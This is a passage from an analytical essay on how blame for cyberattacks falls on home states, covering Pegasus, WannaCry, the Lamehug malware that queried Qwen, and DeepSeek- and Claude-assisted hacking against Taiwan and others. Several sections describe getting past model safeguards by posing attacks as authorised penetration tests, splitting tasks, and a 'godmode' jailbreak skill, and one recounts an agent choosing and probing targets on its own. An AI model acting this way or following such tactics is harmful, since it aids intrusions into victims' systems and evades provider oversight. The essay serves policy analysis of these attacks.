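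The affair became diplomatic in July 2021, when 17 media organisations published the results of a joint investigation, the Pegasus Project. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022), an account in the American Journal of International Law, reports that the organisations had a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, in over fifty countries, that Pegasus customers might have targeted, and that they confirmed dozens of hacks. President Emmanuel Macron's number was on the list, but this did not prove that anyone had hacked his phone.

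Some of the reports named Morocco as the customer that had targeted Macron and other French officials. DW's *Pegasus* reports that Morocco denied this and sued Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, the journalists' group behind the investigation, for defamation. NSO denied that Macron had been a target.

France took the matter up with Israel because the Israeli Defence Ministry has to approve exports of such tools. Macron telephoned Prime Minister Naftali Bennett to ask for an explanation, and Bennett told him that he had inherited the problem from his predecessor and was investigating, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, then flew to Paris to brief his French counterpart, Florence Parly. A source in the French ministry said Parly wanted to find out what the Israeli government had known about its customers' activities, according to the Deccan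 Herald. Gantz said that Israel licensed such exports only to states, and only for fighting terrorism and crime. The two governments later held secret talks. Euronews (2021) quoted an Israeli official as saying that by November, Bennett and Macron had agreed to handle the affair "discreetly".

Gantz's answer is weaker than it sounds, because a licence that forbids misuse only helps if the licensing state acts when it learns of misuse. The Defence Ministry said in July 2021 that it would revoke licences after human rights violations. Yet the New York Times reported that Israel had issued new licences for sales to Saudi Arabia, including one to NSO, after the link between Pegasus and the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi had become public. If that is right, Israel chose to license these sales despite a specific warning about misuse.

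Israel tightened its rules at the end of 2021, telling customers that it could limit or disconnect their systems if they broke the terms. Udayavani, an Indian news outlet, notes that this came days after reports that someone had used NSO's spyware to hack 11 US State Department employees in Uganda.

### Washington penalises the company

On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware firm, on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods or software covered by American export controls needs a licence, and the department said it would normally refuse licences for these two. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the department listed them because they had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it maliciously. The department did not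 name those governments.

The State Department distinguished the companies from Israel. JNS's *US blacklists Israeli cyber-surveillance companies NSO Group and Candiru* quotes it as saying, "We are not taking action against countries or governments where these entities are located." Israeli officials were still furious, having reportedly been told less than an hour before the announcement. Privately, Washington did treat Israel as to some degree answerable. A State Department spokesperson told the Israeli investigative outlet Shomrim that the United States had raised the companies' conduct with the Israeli government (*U.S. Confirms*).

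The blame for Pegasus therefore fell unevenly. NSO was publicly penalized, although its customers did the spying and Israel had approved the sales. France and the United States questioned Israel, mostly in private. The customers were accused in the press, but at least in Morocco's case the accusations did no lasting damage to relations with France. In July 2026 Forbidden Stories (2026) reported that Morocco had also targeted Sébastien Lecornu with Pegasus in 2019, when he was a junior member of the French government. Lecornu, by then prime minister, was in Rabat that week with 12 ministers to cement a reconciliation.

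### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO in California in October 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 devices. According to the complaint, NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app, built a program that imitated the app's normal traffic, and used that program to send malicious code through WhatsApp's servers.

NSO argued that foreign governments had done the hacking, and that the immunity protecting those governments from lawsuits should also protect their supplier. In November 2021 a federal appeals court unanimously rejected the immunity claim because NSO was not a state. A company can therefore be liable for its own part in an operation even when a government carried it out. The court did not have to decide whether Israel, or any customer, had broken international law.

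WhatsApp won on liability against NSO in late 2024, and in 2025 a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the award excessive and cut the total to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO has appealed the liability finding, the ban and the damages, and both sides were still filing briefs as of the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

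In June 2026 WhatsApp (2026) asked the court to hold NSO in contempt for continuing to target its users. A Meta investigator said he had found 23 new accounts with technical traits that Meta associated with NSO. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton refused the request on 16 October. WhatsApp had withheld details of how the investigator found the accounts, for fear of teaching spyware companies how to hide, and she did not think the evidence was clear and convincing without those details. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. A government accusing a home state would also have to choose between publishing its evidence, and losing the methods it used to gather it, and asking everyone to trust it, as Bossert partly did over North Korea.

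NSO's nationality has become less clear. CyberScoop reported that by November 2025 the company had confirmed American investment and chosen a former American envoy to Israel as its executive chairman. NSO had also told the court that the ban would stop the US government from using its products.

### Testing the licensing explanation

One explanation for the different treatment of Israel and the United States is that governments blame a home state more when it licenses each sale than when it has lost control of the tool. Israel could refuse each export, while the United States had no say in what North Korea did with a stolen exploit.

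Some of the evidence fits. France's president demanded an explanation from Israel's prime minister, whereas Britain made no public demand of Washington, even though WannaCry led to thousands of cancelled medical appointments there. But the most prominent public accusation against either home state was Putin's against the United States, which had lost control of its hacking tool. No country sanctioned Israel, and the US State Department explicitly said that it wasn't acting against Israel.

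WannaCry hit Britain and Russia with the same leaked NSA tool, but their governments responded differently. Britain suffered serious harm and kept quiet about the NSA. Putin blamed American agencies within three days, even though he played down the harm to Russia. He may have been understating it, since Bossert later listed Russia among the places that "took this one badly". Licensing cannot explain why the two responses differed, since there was no licence in either case. The two countries' relations with Washington explain it much better.

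The attacker's identity probably mattered too. North Korea was easy to blame. Bossert admitted that the United States had already used almost every form of pressure on it "short of starving the people", so it risked little by making another accusation. France had more to lose by accusing Morocco, and questioning Israel may have been a convenient way to respond to the hacking without breaking with Rabat. With only two cases, which differ in many ways, nobody can say how much of Israel's trouble came from the licences alone.

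The licences do seem to explain the kind of request France made. A state that approves each sale has files on the customers, so Parly could sensibly ask what Israel knew. Such a state can also refuse the next sale or threaten to disconnect a customer. After the leak, Washington could only warn people and promise to protect its other exploits better. Licensing gives other governments a reason to approach the home state even when they don't want to punish it.

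### A leaked exploit, licensed spyware and published weights

| | The NSA's exploit | Pegasus | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | A state agency | A private company | Usually a private company |
| Purpose | Breaking into computers | Breaking into phones | General use |
| How the attacker got it | From a leak, after a theft | By buying it under an Israeli licence | By downloading it, as anyone can |
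| What the home state could decide | Whether to report the flaw or keep it | Whether to allow each export | At most, whether to allow the release |
| Control after that | None over copies | The customer's system could be limited or disconnected | None over copies |
| Could defenders examine it beforehand? | Not until the leak | No | Yes |

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer has as little control over that copy as the NSA had over its exploit after the leak. Investigators traced WannaCry to North Korea through the attackers' habits and infrastructure, not the American origin of the exploit. Investigators of C would likewise probably learn more from the man's habits than from the name of his model.

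An exploit, though, is easier to defend against than a model that can look for new flaws. An exploit depends on a particular flaw, and Microsoft's patch closed that flaw for everyone who installed it. Defenders can also patch whatever flaws the model finds, but the copy in D can still be used to find and attack others.

The developer in A meant to publish its model, just as NSO meant to sell Pegasus, and A's government may have had the power to stop the release. Neither the developer nor the government can say that the model was stolen. But Israel decided on sales to particular buyers, whose records it could check. A decision to allow publication covers every future user at once, including the hospital's own IT department, and produces no customer list that E could ask to see. The case against NSO is also hard to apply to a developer. The Commerce Department penalised NSO for supplying governments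 that misused its product, and WhatsApp accused it of sending malicious code through WhatsApp's own servers, but a company that only publishes weights has done neither.

A developer that runs its model for customers is much closer to NSO, because it can still cut them off. If the man in C had rented the model that way, E could ask the developer what it knew about him and ask A what it had required the developer to check, much as Parly asked Israel about Pegasus. The United States could also restrict such a company's access to American technology without accusing its home state of anything, though this would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

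Neither precedent fits a release that is lawful, public and deliberate. Smith criticised the NSA for keeping a dangerous flaw secret from the people who could have fixed it. A published model is open to everyone, and E's own experts could have tested it on the day it came out. For most models, A also has a good defence in that its company published a general tool with many ordinary uses, while the NSA and NSO both set out to build tools for breaking into other people's devices.

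## Lamehug, 2025: a Chinese model in Russian malware against Ukraine

In July 2025 Ukraine disclosed an attack that was closer to the hospital case than WannaCry or Pegasus were, because the attackers had used an ordinary published model. Officials had received emails that seemed to come from a ministry representative and had malware in the attachment. The malware used a Chinese AI model to write its commands. CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, learned of the emails on 10 July. It named the malware Lamehug and described it a week later in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). It attributed the attack to hackers who work for Russia.

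### How the malware used the model

Unlike most malware, which carries its commands in its own code, Lamehug carried short requests in plain English, lightly encoded to make them harder to spot. When someone opened the attachment, the program sent these requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model that Alibaba had trained and published. It did so through Hugging Face, where people can send requests to hosted models or download them. The model wrote commands for collecting details about the computer and copying documents, and Lamehug ran them unchecked and sent the results to the attackers. Some versions posed as an AI image generator and made pictures for the user while the commands ran. The Hacker News (2025), which quotes CERT-UA's notice, reported that nobody yet knew how successful the attack had been.

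This design may have helped the malware get past security software, which often looks for known malicious code. But Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that the attackers could have had a model write the commands in advance, tested them, and put them in the malware. Querying the model during the attack was less reliable and probably left records with the AI service. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks concluded that the hackers were trying out a new technique on Ukraine. He noted in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025) that the code was basic and did little to hide its use of AI.

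Lamehug was barely an agent. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the American research organisation MITRE, called it "fairly primitive" in the Infosecurity Magazine article *MITRE*. People had scripted all of its control logic, and the model only turned fixed requests into commands. The operator's responsibility is therefore clearer than in the hospital case, where the agent picked its own victim. It is also hard to see what Alibaba should have trained the model to refuse, since a system administrator might ask for much the same commands.

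### Four countries in one attack

| Party | Who | Country | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | APT28, according to CERT-UA | Russia | Wrote the requests and chose the targets |
| Developer | Alibaba | China | Trained and published the model |
| Host | Hugging Face, probably with a partner | United States | Passed the requests to a running copy of the model |
| Victim | Government bodies | Ukraine | Received the emails |

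The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes Hugging Face as an American company, but Hugging Face may not have run the model itself. The web addresses that Simonovich found in the malware suggest that Hugging Face passed the requests to a company called Hyperbolic. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* lists Hyperbolic among the partners whose computers customers can use through its site. In either case, the requests apparently did not go to Alibaba, so Alibaba would have had no more chance to notice this attack than the developer in A had.

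APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, is associated with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. If GRU officers carried out the attack in their official capacity, it was an act of the Russian state under Article 4. Ukraine would still have to name a rule that Russia broke, which would be difficult because international law does not clearly forbid spying. A case against China would fail before that point, because nothing connects a Chinese official to the attack.

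### Whom Ukraine and its allies blamed

CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with "moderate" confidence. SSSCIP, the government agency CERT-UA belongs to, published an English account on 28 July, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), which describes the group as "controlled by Russian special services". The account says the malware used a language model but does not mention Qwen, Alibaba, China or Hugging Face. CERT-UA's original notice had named the model and Hugging Face as technical details.

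CERT-UA did not explain why it suspected APT28, as the British law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributed the same malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, to APT28 without hedging. Google had identified the malware in June, before CERT-UA heard about the emails, and had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Its account of the attack doesn't set out the evidence against APT28 either, so outsiders have to trust the two organisations' judgement. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, treats LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as the same malware and repeats the attribution.

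Ukraine's allies also accused APT28 that summer, but over other attacks. In July 2025 Britain blamed the group for malware called Authentic Antics and sanctioned 18 Russians, Resilience Media reported. No ally appears to have imposed penalties over Lamehug.

No government appears to have held China, Alibaba or Hugging Face responsible. The closest thing to an accusation is in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, which lists Alibaba as a developer in the incident. The database's Japanese page, *インシデント 1220*, also calls Hugging Face an alleged developer, although it hosted the model rather than trained it. These labels record who made or supplied a system and do not imply wrongdoing.

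The restraint is weak evidence of how governments would behave in a harder case. Ukraine was already at war with Russia and did not need a second culprit. The attack also had no known effect as dramatic as closing a hospital.

In a different case from 2025, hackers linked to China used Claude, a closed American model, in a spying campaign. The homeland security committee of the US House of Representatives then asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, to testify, according to KnowTechie. Anthropic was within the committee's reach and, unlike Alibaba, had been running the model the hackers used.

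### What the host could have done

Hugging Face was in a better position to help. Simonovich found about 270 access tokens in the malware, which are keys that identify the Hugging Face account behind each request. Google thinks the attackers probably stole the tokens. If so, the account records would have led investigators to more victims, not to Russia. But Lamehug sent its requests from the infected computers, so any log of their origin could have shown which offices had opened the attachment.

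Hugging Face could also have cancelled the tokens. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that malware of this kind stops working when it loses its keys. The attackers could still have released a new version with new ones. It is unclear whether Hugging Face cancelled the tokens, and it may have done so quietly. It does not appear to have made a public statement about Lamehug, and Google's account of the attack mentions no action by it, though in the same publication Google reports disabling accounts and other assets of hackers who had misused its own model, Gemini.

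So during the attack, the United States was probably better placed than China to stop it. If Ukraine had sent Washington the tokens and Washington had ignored them, Ukraine could fairly have complained, though perhaps only on political grounds, given the American position on due diligence.

None of this would have helped if the attackers had run Qwen on their own server. PromptLock, ransomware that researchers discovered in August 2025, ran an open-weight OpenAI model locally. It turned out to be an academic project, which no one could have worked out from its use of an American model.

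### How much a Chinese model says about the operator

If investigators know only that an attack used a Chinese model, they should suspect a Chinese operator somewhat more than before. They can calculate how much more with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Say that Chinese operators carry out 30% of attacks of this kind, that 60% of them use a Chinese model, and that 40% of other operators do too. Out of 1,000 attacks, Chinese operators carry out 300 and use a Chinese model in 180. Others carry out 700 and use one in 280. That makes 460 attacks with a Chinese model, of which 180, or about 39%, have a Chinese operator. As a formula:

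P(Chinese operator | Chinese model) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

The clue raises the probability from 30% to 39%, so the operator is still more likely to come from somewhere else. The result depends on the ratio between the two rates of use, here 60 to 40, not on how common the model is overall. The table keeps the 30% starting point and varies the rates.

| Model found | Use by Chinese operators | Use by others | Probability of a Chinese operator |
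|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy that few people outside China have | 5% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Chinese model with few foreign users | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Chinese model with many foreign users | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Chinese model equally popular everywhere | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Chinese model that Chinese operators tend to avoid | 40% | 60% | 22% |

As a Chinese model becomes popular abroad, its value as a clue approaches zero. Qwen had lost much of that value by 2025, when its cumulative downloads overtook those of Meta's Llama (Taipei Times, 2025). The last row is more plausible than it looks, because some Chinese hackers use DeepSeek but others prefer American models. Google found hackers linked to China using Gemini at several stages of their attacks, and ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a China-based group that used it to compile information on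 people in Pakistan. Nobody has published reliable rates for either group of operators, so investigators who want to use this clue have to guess the most important numbers.

The investigators would also have started with a much lower probability that China was behind Lamehug, because Russia was in the middle of its invasion and had far more reason to send malware to Ukrainian officials. If they had started at 5%, the 60% and 40% rates would have raised that to about 7%. OECD's *Russian-Linked GREYVIBE Hackers Use AI Tools in Cyberattacks on Ukraine* (2026) records a group that has used ChatGPT and Gemini against Ukrainian targets since August 2025. If Ukraine had gone by the models' country of origin, it would have suspected China of Lamehug and the United States of the GREYVIBE attacks.

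A Chinese operator also might not work for the Chinese government. If half of the Chinese operators in the example do, and they choose models the same way as the other half, finding a Chinese model raises the probability of a Chinese state attack from 15% to about 20%, which is very weak grounds for summoning an ambassador.

### Choosing a model to mislead

Some operators might choose a model to frame another country rather than because it works well. Russian hackers have tried to mislead investigators before, and SSSCIP's *Russia's Cyber Tactics H1 2023* (2023) lists manipulated attribution and false-flag operations, in which attackers pose as someone else, among the tactics to study. A model is an easy disguise because, in a program like Lamehug, switching to another hosted model may take little more than changing a name in the code. Imitating another group's servers and working habits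 takes more effort.

In the example, 420 of the 700 attacks by other operators did not use a Chinese model. If one in ten of those operators switches to one in order to look Chinese, the probability falls from 39% to 36%. For the model with few foreign users, which looks like a stronger clue, the same amount of deception has a larger effect, lowering the probability from 72% to about 58%. A careful impostor would pick a model that hardly anyone outside China uses, because investigators would treat it as stronger evidence than Qwen.

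Such an attacker would probably add other false clues, such as Chinese comments in the code or activity during Beijing office hours. Investigators who treated each clue as independent evidence would be counting one deception several times. They would do better to look for evidence that is harder to fake or that the attacker did not expect them to see, such as a payment or a server left over from an earlier operation.

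Superficial clues can be misleading even when nobody planted them. After a hack that cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, a group with a name modeled on those of young Western hacking gangs claimed responsibility, and people assumed that teenagers had done it. According to Lawfare, The New York Times later reported that the hackers were Russian, though it remained unclear whether the group was also involved.

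There is no sign that APT28 chose Qwen to implicate China. Qwen2.5-Coder was free to use, built for programming and available through a service that many companies already trust. These features are enough to explain the choice. If the group was trying to frame China, it failed, since CERT-UA named a Russian group within a week.

The trick would be more likely to work on a government that already expected Chinese attacks. If its investigators started out 70% sure that an attack was Chinese, instead of 30%, the same rates of 60% and 40% would make them 78% sure. Almost all of that confidence would come from their earlier beliefs, but the model would be the easiest part of their case to show reporters.

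## DeepSeek in attacks on Taiwan and other Asian targets, 2026

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese attacks a day on hospitals, banks and other key infrastructure in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, according to Blanchard and Satter in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). In the summer of 2026, three groups of security researchers described hackers who had used AI against Taiwan and other targets, mostly in Asia. All three found signs that the hackers were Chinese, and two found that they had used DeepSeek. In the Lamehug attack, the operator and the model came from different countries. When both seem to come from China, it is harder to tell whether a government is blaming China for the operator or for the model.

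### The intrusion into Taiwan's government

On 12 August, the Israeli security company Dream published a report on a break-in at an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the American security company Tenable, dates the attack to 1–4 July and describes how it worked. The operator combined two free AI agent frameworks, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, into a system that ran up to eight agents at once. The agents started at one government portal, whose login system openly listed technical details of the sites connected to it, and used those details to map 21 systems. They guessed passwords based on employee numbers, solved the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to block automated logins, and got into 85 accounts.

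The agents copied more than 2,500 personnel records and then turned to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. It is unclear how far they got there. Lagonsin (2026) writes in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the operation moved into the nuclear agency, while Blanchard and Satter say only that the agents scanned it for weaknesses. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, told reporters that humans had picked the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework.

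Dream's evidence is a 160-megabyte archive from the agents' workspace. The operators wrote their messages in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while the stolen records were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. The choice of targets also matched earlier Chinese spying. From this, Tenable infers that the most likely culprit was a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic hacker, with the state itself a close second. It also considered a false flag. An impostor could have written in simplified Chinese too, and Dream declined to share the archive with Reuters, so outsiders cannot check it. When Tenable wrote, no second company had confirmed a link to any Chinese state body.

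Some reports were less careful. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* links the hacker to China in its headline, though it acknowledges that Dream did not attribute the attack to a specific actor.

There is even less evidence about which model the agents used, and Lee (2026) notes in *Dark models* that Dream could not identify it. The operator got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised penetration test, which is a break-in that a system's owner orders to find weaknesses. This doesn't identify the model, since hackers have told Claude the same story. Tenable groups the attack with others and lists DeepSeek among the tools that these attackers shared. DeepSeek may have been used against Taiwan's government, but nobody has shown that it was.

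Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August. It said that the hackers had combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw, and that the attack had come from an "overseas source". Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry said it had determined the source but did not disclose it. The ministry named no country, but a Taipei Times editorial a week later described the campaign as "believed to be linked to China".

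Taiwan is willing to accuse China in general, and its security bureau's annual count lists an average of 2.63 million Chinese attacks a day. Perhaps the ministry could not connect this particular attack to the Chinese state, or did not want to reveal how it had. Accusing China of a single attack invites requests for proof in a way that publishing a daily average does not.

### A lone operator in Zhuhai

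The evidence about DeepSeek is much better in a case published on 30 July by Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking operator had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory and accidentally exposed its contents online, including target lists, passwords for AI services and logs of the agent's work. Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, in southern China, and describes the person as an opportunist who claims to be a security researcher, but does not connect them to the Chinese government.

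In a session logged on 7 May 2026, the agent on its own downloaded a published exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent judged Langflow not worth more effort, compared ten kinds of software and chose n8n, a popular automation tool with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three running old versions, but could not break in because their forms required a login. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task.

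The agent's attacks on Chinese computers failed, but the operator succeeded by hand, using a flaw in Citrix network equipment to copy data from three organisations and another flaw to run commands on 11 servers. The most determined manual attack, on a Malaysian government body, lasted several days. DeepSeek may still have contributed to the successful break-ins, because the operator had built a news service that used it to pick out exploitable flaws from security notices. But if Malaysia complained to Beijing, it would have a far stronger case about the operator than about the model.

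Unit 42 thinks the operator chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. OpenAI's account supports part of this explanation: the company confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The evidence about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is weaker. The operator had used it only to test connections, so the logs contain no refusals to help with an attack. Convenience could also explain the choice, because the operator reached DeepSeek directly but sent requests to the American tools through a third-party service that made them harder to trace.

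The framework, Hermes Agent, was American. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* says that Nous Research, a laboratory in New York, released it in February 2026. According to Unit 42, it had no built-in safety layer and came with a skill called "godmode", a set of instructions for getting around models' safeguards. Nobody appears to have blamed the United States for that skill. If developers are responsible for what they control, Nous Research should answer for including it, just as DeepSeek should answer for how easily its model complies with requests to help with attacks.

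### Did DeepSeek double the attacks?

TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks hackers, made the broadest of the three claims. In a Bloomberg article of 24 August, republished as NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, it said state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malware. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), says they did this "by integrating" DeepSeek. That wording makes DeepSeek the cause of the increase, whereas TeamT5 only compared attacks before and after the groups began using AI.

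TeamT5's evidence that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek comes from scripts and logs it obtained from them. One group, Grimfengxi, had DeepSeek write exploits, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 said it could not always identify the model.

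This evidence doesn't show how many attacks the groups would have carried out without DeepSeek. The article does not give the number of attacks, the periods compared or what TeamT5 counted as an attack. Beijing may have ordered more spying, or the groups that adopted AI first may already have been expanding. TeamT5 may also have become better at finding attacks, especially if agents leave logs where others can find them, as the one in Zhuhai did. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), even the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

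To separate AI's effect from the rest, TeamT5 would have to compare the groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopters went from 100 attacks a year to 210, and the others from 100 to 170. The increase due to AI would be:

(210 − 100) − (170 − 100) = 40

So AI would account for 40 of the 110 extra attacks, provided that the two sets of groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. DeepSeek's own effect can be isolated by comparing its users with similar groups that used only other models. If those groups went from 100 to 200 attacks, DeepSeek itself would have added 10. Those 10 attacks are what matters for blaming China as the model's home state, because hackers who could not get DeepSeek would probably have used something else.

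Hackers were already using American models. TeamT5 said that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, posing as an engineer running security tests. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft found that a Chinese start-up with about ten employees, which sold hacking tools to at least four groups, had asked ChatGPT for help decrypting messages stolen from a Western think tank. Other hackers used American and Chinese models together. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that Hunt.io researchers discovered in June, with targets in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. The attackers used both Claude Code and DeepSeek to rework exploits and write phishing pages.

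Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, argues that DeepSeek does make a difference, because hackers want Western models but have to put much more effort into bypassing their safeguards. That is plausible, and it fits OpenAI's refusals in the Zhuhai case. But some hackers evidently do bypass them. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED story about four groups that were active between May and August. They mostly used Claude, with some DeepSeek, and got around the safeguards of both. Only one group worked in Chinese, while the others worked in Russian, Indonesian, and a mixture of Spanish and English. CrowdStrike could study these four because they had left their servers open, so more careful hackers may have different preferences.

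### Do Chinese developers make attackers harder to see?

Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *Dark models* (September 2026) that hackers are turning to Chinese models because they are cheap and have weak safeguards. Lee adds that the companies behind those models, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use. As hackers switch, the authorities therefore lose a source of warnings and evidence, and attackers become harder to detect and punish. Lee is more concerned about this than about the number of attacks DeepSeek causes.

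By contrast, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, according to the American think tank CFR. Lawfare reports that Claude did most of the technical work, while people decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, calls the approach "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful".

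Just Security says that the campaign was discovered and stopped only because the hackers used a proprietary model, whose developer could see what they were doing and cut them off. "Only" may be too strong, because some researchers sceptical of Anthropic's report pointed out that the hackers relied on well-known open-source tools, which victims should have been able to detect themselves. Still, Anthropic could see one operator's requests against many victims, which no victim could see from its own network.

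If the hackers had downloaded an American open-weight model instead, its developer would not have seen how they used it. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google has found China-linked hackers doing something similar. They install open models on cloud networks they have broken into, out of sight of any commercial AI service. Neither a Chinese nor an American developer can report what happens on those machines.

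| Attack | Model | Where it ran | Could the developer see the requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, September 2025 | Claude | On a service Anthropic could monitor | Yes |
| Zhuhai operator | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | Yes |
| Groups in TeamT5's report | DeepSeek, and others not always identified | Not reported | Only if they used its service |
| Intrusion into Taiwan's government | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
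| Hackers tracked by Google | Open models | Hacked cloud networks | No |

Lee's argument therefore holds for hosted models but not for downloaded ones. The Zhuhai case is the best evidence for it, because the same operator used services from both countries. OpenAI disabled an account before hearing from Unit 42. DeepSeek could also have seen the requests, but Unit 42 mentions no action by it. DeepSeek may have closed the account without announcing it, and it did not answer Bloomberg's questions about hackers. If it did act, it did not share information that Malaysia could have used.

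A Chinese developer may also have legal reasons to stay silent when the hackers work for the state. Lawfare notes that China's intelligence law protects organisations that cooperate with intelligence work and overrides DeepSeek's privacy policy. DeepSeek seems very unlikely to publish a report on the Ministry of State Security, though an American company would probably not expose an American agency's operation either.

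Developers' reports are only one way of catching hackers. In the Zhuhai, Hunt.io and CrowdStrike cases, researchers found servers that the attackers had left open, and Dream recovered its attackers' workspace. Chinese hackers could stay active for years even before AI agents. Lee describes a contractor group, known to the FBI as QTFY, that built its own scanning system and worked from May 2018 until June 2026 for a company whose clients included the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department seized its domains on 26 August without needing a report from any AI company. Attackers may also become harder to identify for reasons unrelated to the developer's country. Uren describes a group, probably Chinese, that spied on governments in Central Asia and apparently used AI to write the same malware in two programming languages, which makes it harder for investigators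 to link its attacks.

Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts but could not arrest anyone. If the hackers were in China, only the Chinese government could arrest them, and it would be equally reluctant to arrest its own spies whichever model they had used.

### When the operator and the model share a country

After the Claude campaign, blame fell on China, the operators' state. Members of Congress had questions for Anthropic, but nobody appears to have argued that the United States was responsible because the model was American. This is imperfect evidence that blame generally falls on the operators' state rather than the model's country of origin, because the accuser was an American company with no reason to implicate its own government, and the two countries were already rivals.

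If Chinese hackers do the same thing with DeepSeek, the legal position is almost identical. If the Chinese government instructed Grimfengxi to carry out an attack, the attack is attributable to China under Article 8, whichever model Grimfengxi used. The model's origin would matter only if the state had also used its power over the developer, for example by ordering DeepSeek to help the hackers or hide their records. The intelligence law makes that conceivable, but none of the three reports contains evidence of it.

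It does make a practical difference when a private operator and the developer are in the same country. In the hospital case, A could regulate the developer, C could arrest the operator and D could switch off the servers. In the Zhuhai case, China could arrest the operator and also order DeepSeek to close the account and hand over its records. If Malaysia sent Unit 42's findings to Beijing and Beijing did nothing, Malaysia would have a much stronger due diligence complaint than E has against A, because its complaint would concern a known person in China and a service run by a Chinese company. The complaint would be just as strong if DeepSeek had never published its weights. China might want to help, since the agent had been trying to break into Chinese computers.

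Politically, though, when the hackers and the model both come from China, it is easy to merge the accusation that China sent the hackers with the accusation that its AI industry made the attack possible. Evidence for the first can then seem to prove the second, as when a doubling of attacks by Chinese groups is attributed to DeepSeek. One check is to ask whether the blame would change if the hackers had used a different model. Slime22 used Claude inside a Taiwanese company's network, and TeamT5 still treated it as a Chinese group. If Slime22 had used DeepSeek instead, the intrusion and Taiwan's complaint against the hackers would have been the same.

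## The South Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026

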